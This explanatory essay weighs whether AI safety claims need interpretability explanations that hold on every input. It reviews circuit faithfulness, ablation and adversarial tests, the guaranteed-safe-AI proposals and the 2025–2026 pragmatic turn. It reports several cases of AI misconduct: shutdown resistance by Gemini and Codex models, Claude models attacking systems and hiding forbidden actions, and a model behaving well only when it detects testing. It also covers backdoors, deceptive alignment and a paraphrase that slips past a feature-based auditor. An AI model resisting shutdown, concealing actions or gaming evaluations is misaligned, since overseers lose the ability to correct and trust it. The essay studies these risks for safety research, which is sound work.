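# Do safety claims need circuit explanations that hold on every input?

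## What a circuit explanation claims, and for which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's output by identifying which parts of the network computed it and what each part did. The most common form of explanation is a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. Part of the appeal is safety, because people who knew how a model arrives at its answers might be able to say in advance what it will never do. How much a circuit helps support such a claim depends on which inputs the explanation holds for, and for most published circuits the evidence covers a narrow set of similar sentences.

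### The network as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The models in this literature are mostly transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Each component reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that because these outputs are added together, any component can influence any component downstream, even many layers later.

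One can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. A circuit is a small subgraph. The researcher chooses how fine to make the nodes. The five models in Li and Subramani's main experiments have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if a node is a whole head or MLP block, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 if it is a single MLP neuron. The choice affected their results. The coarse circuits contained much the same components whatever the task, so switching off another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as switching off the task's own. The neuron-level circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

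### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that researchers have examined most thoroughly comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which is tiny by present standards. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

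A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat. Other heads, active at the end of the sentence, use that signal to shift attention away from John. A last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the name that still receives attention, Mary. A few heads make the correct answer less likely, and a set of backup heads takes over the copying only when the main Name Movers are disabled.

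The account also has a large gap, because Wang and colleagues did not explain what the MLP blocks do, even though the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of trying to understand networks completely, cites this omission and the circuit's large size as signs of how far the field had to go in 2022.

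### Ablation and faithfulness

To show that 26 heads produce the behaviour, researchers have to switch off, or ablate, the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. Ablating a component means replacing its activity with some other value to see what depends on it. Researchers commonly use three kinds of replacement.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is easy to do, but the results tend to be noisy because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the signal's average level. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name belongs in a given slot but not which name it is. Resample ablation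 uses the component's output from a single other input, such as the same sentence with different names.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured it with the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so later papers quote a figure of 87%.

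Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole list of next-token probabilities. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the full model's probability to the circuit's for each token, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the full model's probability for that token. The result is zero when the two lists agree exactly, and it is large when the circuit gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the full model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm that prunes a network's edges one at a time. Like the 87%, its score for the resulting circuit is an average, in this case of the KL divergence over a dataset.

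### Four things that can change

The 87% figure is for one set of heads, which Wang and colleagues found with one dataset and tested on one family of sentences with one kind of ablation. An explanation that still holds when one of these changes may fail when another does.

The sentences vary less than they appear to. In the version of the dataset that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists, the object is always one of eight words, among them "ring", "kiss", "basketball" and "snack". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) kept the task but inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle of the sentence. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names no longer gives an answer. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time, and the circuit did better than the full model on the altered sentences.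 Its faithfulness, the ratio of its logit difference to the model's, was 0.895 on the original sentences, 1.285 with one extra "Mary", and 2.586 with two.

A score above 1 is a failure here because the circuit is supposed to describe the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the test's ablation, which had cut the repeat-detecting heads off from every word except the last "John", so John was the only name those heads could flag. When they ran a new search for circuits on the new sentences, they found all the same heads and only some additional edges. So the list of parts still applied to the new inputs, but the three-step account of what the parts do was no longer correct.

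Other work suggests that even the parts of a circuit can differ between sentence templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small has to make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small also cluster by sentence format. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be out of reach, because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task.

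The ablation value can change even when the inputs stay fixed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-ran the test of the indirect-object circuit with small variations. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual edges instead of whole nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%.

They also looked at a toy transformer with a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge looks dispensable under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both answers are correct, so the circuit for a task is not well defined until somebody specifies the ablation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026),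 in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly give separate formal definitions for circuits that hold across a range of inputs and circuits that hold across a range of ablation values.

The circuit a search returns may also depend on which examples are in the discovery dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew their datasets 100 times at random from the same pool and repeated the search each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a procedure that keeps only components that would provably stay in the circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. They distinguish this from a guarantee about how a fixed circuit behaves when its input changes. A circuit could be stable in their sense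 and still misdescribe the model on a sentence unlike any in the dataset.

This kind of instability may also be less damaging than it sounds. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but they worked about equally well on each other's words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core of edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A search may be picking one of many equivalent descriptions. That is reassuring if the goal is to know what the model computes, but less so if the goal is to remove a behaviour by removing its circuit, because an equivalent route may remain. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

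Last, an adversary may choose the inputs. An average score is still informative when the inputs are merely new, but an adversary needs only one input on which the explanation fails, and can reuse it. Wang and colleagues' checks illustrate the difference between sampling and searching, although they searched over heads, not sentences. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close when they removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. When they picked heads one by one to make the gap as wide as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) later searched over sentences and found that this circuit fails badly on some ordinary examples of its own task.

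Averages can also make a circuit look worse than it is. Miller and colleagues found single sentences on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues argue that such extremes are largely harmless because the score is a ratio with the full model's behaviour in the denominator, so it becomes very large when the model barely shows the behaviour. This argument seems right for ratios, but KL divergence has no such denominator, so dismissing a large value there would require a different argument.

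### Presence, absence and the limits of sampling

How much this matters depends on the kind of claim the explanation is meant to support. One well-tested case can establish a claim of presence, meaning a claim that a model has some mechanism or flaw, and results on other inputs can't overturn it. For example, Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that repeating both names would confuse GPT-2 small. When they tested this, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the normal sentences.

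A claim of absence is a claim that no input in a domain produces some behaviour, for example that no prompt will get a model to write working malware. One counterexample refutes it. Successful tests alone cannot establish it unless they cover every input in the domain, which they never do for open-ended text.

Tests on sampled prompts can put an upper limit on how often failures occur. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from those a model will receive in use, and none produces a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/n.

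Even 30,000 clean samples are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million, a tester would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of seeing even one failure in those samples, yet a service that handles a billion prompts a day would still produce about ten failures daily. Ruling out that rate by sampling would take about 300 million clean results. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use similar reasoning to derive sample sizes for circuits. They calculate that 59 random draws are enough to put an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the KL divergence for all but the worst 5% of cases, but the draws give no bound for that 5%.

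The 3/n estimate is also optimistic, since it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. People trying to break a model choose their prompts deliberately, so the rule does not bound the failure rate on those prompts.

An explanation of the mechanism could in principle show why a failure cannot happen, even on inputs that nobody has tried. But if the only evidence for the explanation is its average faithfulness on sampled inputs, that evidence cannot rule out failures on other inputs. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some hold that a safety claim needs a worst-case explanation, with an error bound that holds for every input in the domain, including rare and adversarial ones. Others hold that distribution-bound explanations, which researchers test on one specified set of inputs and claim only for that set, are enough for debugging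 and for science. A third group, centred on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wants heuristic explanations, which use a model's weights to estimate its behaviour without proving a bound.

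## The case for requiring explanations that hold on every input

Researchers who want worst-case explanations start from what testing can miss. Different authors defend different parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A dangerous model may behave well on every input that anyone tests.
2. Components outside a circuit may matter only on rare inputs, so a circuit can score well on average and still leave out the part that causes harm.
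3. Training and attackers both tend to find the inputs on which a check fails.
4. A claim about untested inputs therefore needs an argument from the model's weights.

### Deceptive models and rare triggers

Even ordinary faults can survive a lot of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. More testing might have caught those faults, but it would do little against a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The paper cites work from 2021 on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

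More testing may not help with deceptive alignment either. In this scenario, a model behaves well only when its input has features that distinguish tests from real use. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because test prompts and real prompts differ in the features that determine the model's behavior, so a model could pass 300 million tests and still fail on the first day of use.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, treats explanations that hold on every input as a central goal for interpretability. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) ranks eight levels of transparency, from inspecting a trained model in the best case to understanding deceptive models in the worst case, with tools that still work when training pushes against them. Hubinger expected the worst-case levels to be harder, especially where deception is involved.

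Nobody knows how often ordinary training would produce such a model, so some researchers build misaligned models on purpose. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) discusses such work at Anthropic, including the paper "Sleeper Agents", which studies how misalignment arises and whether anything removes it. A model with a planted trigger is enough to support the "may" in the first premise, but it can't be used to estimate how likely ordinary training is to produce a misaligned model.

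The premise about components outside the circuit comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. An ablation test can show that a component is unnecessary on the inputs in the dataset, but not on other inputs. Suppose a component matters on one input in a thousand, and a circuit without it scores 0 on that input and 1 on the rest. The circuit's average faithfulness is 0.999, which most researchers would call excellent.

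### Optimisation pressure

Gaps in a check are more worrying when training pushes a model towards them. Suppose a check catches 99% of the ways a model could misbehave. If developers train the model until the check finds nothing wrong, any bad behaviour that remains is one the check misses, so the 99% catch rate no longer gives much assurance.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to definitions of harm, where a simple proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so when a capable system optimises against it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give an example closer to circuits. If researchers edit a reward model (a network that scores another model's behaviour during training) to fit human values better, the model in training may find situations where the edit fails.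 They say this remains speculation until somebody builds a safety measure on circuits.

Attackers deliberately search for gaps, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

The same pressure can affect explanations if AI systems write them. Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, said in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that it is hard to know how far to trust the labels that OpenAI's models produced for neurons. He wants proofs partly to cover "all the edge cases" and partly because a strong optimiser can't game them. Unlike a plausible label, a valid proof of a bound guarantees that the bound is true, however the optimiser found the proof.

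### From failed tests to the weights

People ask for an argument from the weights because of the kind of claim they want to make. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Anthropic co-founder Olah (2023) wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah notes that these claims concern the worst case and inputs unlike the training data, while machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution. One possible route is to find a complete set of the model's features, the individual concepts it represents internally, and go through them all. A complete set would in some sense cover everything the model can do. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

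*Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* criticizes the field for not meeting the same demand. Researchers can show a statement about horses on which a "horse" feature is active, but safety may need a way to tell, for any statement, whether it is about horses.

If the first three premises are true, good results on sampled inputs do not justify a claim about the rest, but it doesn't follow that only an argument from the weights can. Developers could restrict the inputs that reach the model, or have a separate system check each output before it takes effect. An argument from the weights also need not be a proof, and ARC's programme depends on that distinction.

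### Guaranteed safe AI

The most demanding version of the case relies on checking from outside. Guaranteed safe AI is Dalrymple and colleagues' name for a family of approaches that attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system. The guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
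- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The strongest form of the certificate is a proof that the system meets the specification on all inputs. A weaker form is a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, which is much more than a worst-case circuit explanation requires. An error bound on a circuit limits how far the circuit's output can differ from the model's, but it doesn't establish whether that output is harmful.

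They grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. Automated red-teaming, in which a program keeps generating new inputs to make the system fail, is at level 4. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much of the space of possibilities a finite run has missed, level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Measuring average faithfulness on a fixed dataset would rank near the bottom.

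They use bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers design for a specified range of loads, so the example supports having a good theory more than it supports covering every case.

The specification would be hard to write. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm formally and model the circumstances of whoever takes the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also propose starting with narrower products, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded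 AI* lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor and describes a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains.

The argument for guaranteed safe AI only partly supports the demand for better circuits, because the guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI system, as long as the verifier can establish that each output is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention extracting an interpretable policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the network and proving things about that policy. They suspect that this may often be harder, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They conclude that interpretability, like empirical testing, is useful but can't give the assurance that formal verification can.

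### An adversarial test of three circuits

The premise about components outside the circuit is the easiest of the four to test on published work. In 2024 uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the indirect-object circuit and two others, the greater-than circuit and the docstring circuit. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit is in a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks. It takes a Python function whose documentation describes only some of the parameters and names the next one.

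For each task, they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones, and paired every clean input with every corrupted one, making a million pairs. For each pair, they applied resample ablation to every edge outside the circuit, taking the replacement values from the corrupted input. They computed the KL divergence for each pair and looked at the largest values as well as the mean.

They also repeated the test with the more restrictive pairing that earlier researchers had used to find and test the circuits. In that pairing, the two indirect-object sentences share a place and an object, the two Python functions differ only in the parameter names in the documentation, and the two greater-than sentences share an event and a century.

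| Circuit | Mean KL, free pairing | Maximum KL, free pairing | Mean KL, original pairing | Maximum KL, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst indirect-object sentences look ordinary. In the worst free pair, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model strongly favours "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer is "them".

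Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst cases involve romantic objects. With the original pairing, seven of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, in seven different sentences. The ten worst free pairs are weak evidence for the pattern, because all four with a "kiss" use the same clean sentence about Erica and Justin. But when the researchers grouped the whole sample by object, the circuit's largest errors were especially large for "kiss" and "necklace". The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when a romantic object appears. That would be a good example of the second premise, but they did not identify the components.

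In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst free pairs used the same corrupted function, which had parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit tended to answer "file", which does not appear in the clean function.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Its failures occur when the clean sentence has a late year such as 1694, which allows only five completions, and the corrupted sentence has a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them. The correct probabilities for the two sentences then differ greatly, so any influence from the corrupted one does the most damage. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's. With the original pairing, the worst case was a sentence that starts in 1520. The model's top completions were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are correct, and the circuit only failed to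 reproduce the model's tendency towards round numbers.

### How much the pairing explains

Most of the average divergence on the indirect-object task came from the free pairing, since the mean falls from 5.15 to 0.59 without it. The circuit's wrong answers also suggest this. In the worst pair, the corrupted sentence has Samuel and Adam going to a garden and Daniel giving a drink to someone, which "them" would naturally complete. The ablation seems to have carried that answer into the output. Other ablation choices can matter as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's nodes, instead of only the selected edges, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

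Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give three reasons for the free pairing: Wang and colleagues' account of the mechanism does not depend on the place or the object, the task does not require the information that the ablation removes, and all the inputs still follow the same template. The first is a good reason, because changing the object should make no difference if the published explanation is right. But the explanation concerns how the model picks a name, and KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens. A circuit could correctly explain why the model gives "Tiffany" a higher probability than "Sean" and still leave out whatever makes a name more probable than "them".

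Some of the free-pairing figures are also hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. Two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs have divergences of 13.50 and 13.35, yet in both, the circuit's most likely token is the correct name, which is also the full model's top token by a clear margin. The most likely of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, and the natural logarithm of 50,000 is about 11, so a divergence above 13 looks too large. The scores listed for the runners-up suggest a divergence much closer to 1. The outputs listed for the original pairing do fit their divergences.

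The original pairing is therefore the better evidence, and it still supports the second premise for two of the three circuits. On the indirect-object task, 99% of pairs had a divergence below 2.49, but the maximum was 8.83, about 15 standard deviations above the mean. If the full model gives a name a probability near 1, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that name a probability of roughly 1 in 7,000. In one of the worst cases, Jacob, who is with Stephen, gives someone a necklace. The full model answers "Stephen", but the circuit assigns nearly all its probability to "Jacob".

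None of these failures came from an attack. The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to examining the worst results from a random sample, in which the object was always one of eight words. A real search would do at least as well at finding failures on the same inputs, and probably better on a wider set. Hadad and colleagues point out more generally that even when a circuit agrees with its model on a finite set of inputs, small perturbations can break that agreement. However, these failures show only that the circuits are incomplete, and nothing links the missing parts to harmful behaviour.

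Wu and colleagues argue that whether a circuit agrees with its model on one input is weak evidence about whether the two run similar algorithms. As a researcher adds edges to a circuit, its output on a particular sentence can move away from the model's even while the circuit improves overall. This objection to relying on single inputs is fair if the aim is to describe the model's usual algorithm. It has less force when someone uses a circuit to argue that a model never gives a certain output, because the two must then agree on every input where the model might give it.

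### Stronger tests from 2026

Later work has tested wider sets of inputs and larger models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice instead of the active. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it worked about as well on a second variant as the circuit found for that second variant. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

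Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways. In one of the larger models, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. Not every change of wording breaks a circuit, since circuits for the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence transferred every time.

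Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can score well while mixing different mechanisms. They ran a circuit search on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half recall of which object was in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on recall, whereas the circuit found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on recall. These are average scores on ordinary prompts. They show that components outside a circuit often matter on other inputs, but they don't measure the worst case.

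Average scores can also mislead researchers choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found cases where the more faithful one behaved worse on held-out inputs. In one set of such cases, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to a real attack, though they targeted replacement networks rather than a circuit. Researchers train these networks to imitate part of a model using a small number of active features that people can label, and circuit tracing in large models often uses them. Ladner and Althoff paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after in five open-weight models. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided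 by the number that appear in either list.

Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the index in the worst-affected layer from 1 to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. In the main example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for that sense of "culture", but a paraphrase activates features for workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the first request and let the second through.

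The models are fragile too, not just the replacement networks. GPT-2 changed its own next-token prediction on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the replacement's output could differ from that of the part of the model it imitates. In GPT-2, this gap grew in later layers. Attacks found real inputs with large errors there, so the gap was not just an artefact of a loose bound.

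## The case for explanations limited to a known set of inputs

Researchers who work with explanations limited to a known set of inputs mostly accept that circuits and features can fail on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't think safety work has to wait for explanations without this weakness. For this reason, Neel Nanda and seven co-workers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that their Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and starts with the simplest tools that might solve them.

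The goal they gave up could have supported claims that something is absent from a model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Nanda says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's complexity to give guarantees that robust.

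### Why a full account looks out of reach

A Google DeepMind team credits interpretability with several successes, such as finding that models plan ahead without showing it in their output and that they internally represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or place. All of these came from a very incomplete understanding of the models. The team thinks a network has some understandable structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress in understanding the structure but little in understanding the heuristics, and the team is content with methods that ignore the heuristics or only bound their effects.

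If this picture is right, it explains why partial explanations are useful but can't support a claim of absence, because the tail may determine the output on a rare input.

The team doubts that anyone will explain the tail soon, for several reasons. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and sometimes several layers, which researchers call superposition. Modern models also work as agents over many steps, so no single pass through the network contains the whole computation, and their behaviour depends on random sampling and on what outside tools return. Some networks are interpretable by design, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough at the scale of the best models.

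In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata challenges the first of these reasons. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be interpreted without first separating mixed features. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

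Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts. Even if they are right, labeling each neuron would not explain what the neurons do together on an arbitrary input. The finding would make the ambitious goal seem more achievable, but it would not address the problems with agents and sampling.

Google DeepMind doesn't rule out the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering either, and treats it as one bet among several. Its argument is about where one more researcher would do the most good. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of technical safety research, estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for that field. The categories overlap, and Google DeepMind finds it hard to say whether ambitious work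 is overcrowded.

Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* saw the change as surrender. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries to be useful within ten years, and that much of the safety field has stopped trying to solve the problem at all. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from marginal improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk even if nothing ever "solves" alignment. The team says it still aims to make advanced AI safe but has given up on complete reverse-engineering, which it thinks safety doesn't require.

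### Judging the work by tasks

Researchers who don't expect a complete explanation need another way to tell a good partial one from a bad one. Google DeepMind's team uses proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a goal for future ones. The team adopted this standard after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

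The rewriting is imperfect, so researchers measured progress by how much of the model's performance it preserved. Scores improved, but the team could not say what a smaller error allowed anyone to do. Tests on tasks were more informative. One test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activity to detect something such as a harmful request. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would be more robust than an ordinary one, and so would generalise better to data unlike its training data. This prediction was mostly wrong. The team mentions one partial exception, a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, but even there they did worse on English-only data.

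This result weakens the hope that human-readable parts will make a tool reliable on inputs that researchers haven't tested. Google DeepMind sees it as a reason to evaluate these tools by their performance on tasks, because the reconstruction scores hadn't revealed the failure. The team still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things that nobody thought to look for, but it advises researchers who already know what they are looking for to build a dataset for it.

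Proxy tasks are also vulnerable to Goodhart's law. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers try to break their own results, test on other distributions and drop a task once it stops tracking the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on someone thinking of the distribution where the tool fails.

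Another objection, made in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that work on a model's internals is more expensive than black-box work, which uses only the model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. If both compete on the same metric, the projects that improve it will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly. For instance, researchers have trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. A simpler test is to predict which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour.

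The team's study of shutdown resistance is an example of the simpler test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

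That is good evidence about what caused this behaviour in this model and setting, but it doesn't show that clear instructions prevent shutdown resistance in general. When the research group Palisade followed up, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

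Lindsey argues from problems Anthropic now has with its own models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led to the decision, and they may be able to find out using interpretability. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, because alignment training often generalises poorly.

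Black-box monitoring may also be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking silently, developers will need monitors that inspect internal activity.

If a monitor examines each input as it arrives, nobody has to prove in advance that an explanation holds on every input. But the monitor still has to work on the inputs it receives, including ones unlike any in its training data, and the disappointing results for probes built on sparse autoencoders suggest that it might not.

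Lindsey's team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, and has started new work that describes cognition at different levels of abstraction. Explaining models completely in terms of small components is no longer its main goal.

### A model that recognised the test

Google DeepMind's leading example of the pragmatic approach is work that Lindsey's team did on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released the model in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting that it was in a test, and when it did, it took the most ethical action, so the tests were measuring its awareness of being tested.

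The researchers tried to suppress this awareness by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They used the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts as a vector, *v*, representing the awareness. They then replaced the activity *h* at some point in the network with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. With the awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

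Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough. Nobody had a circuit for evaluation awareness or knew everything the vector changed. The researchers still learned from some cases of misbehaviour, without surveying all inputs, that the score of 0% was not evidence of good behaviour outside tests.

The 8% covers far fewer situations than a rate of misbehaviour in use would. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety report on a sister model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The report describes a test suite of many similar variants of three scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Both models often said that they were being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the suite to represent real situations of that kind. A rate measured on such tests is weak evidence about ordinary requests, or about extreme situations that the scenarios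 don't resemble.

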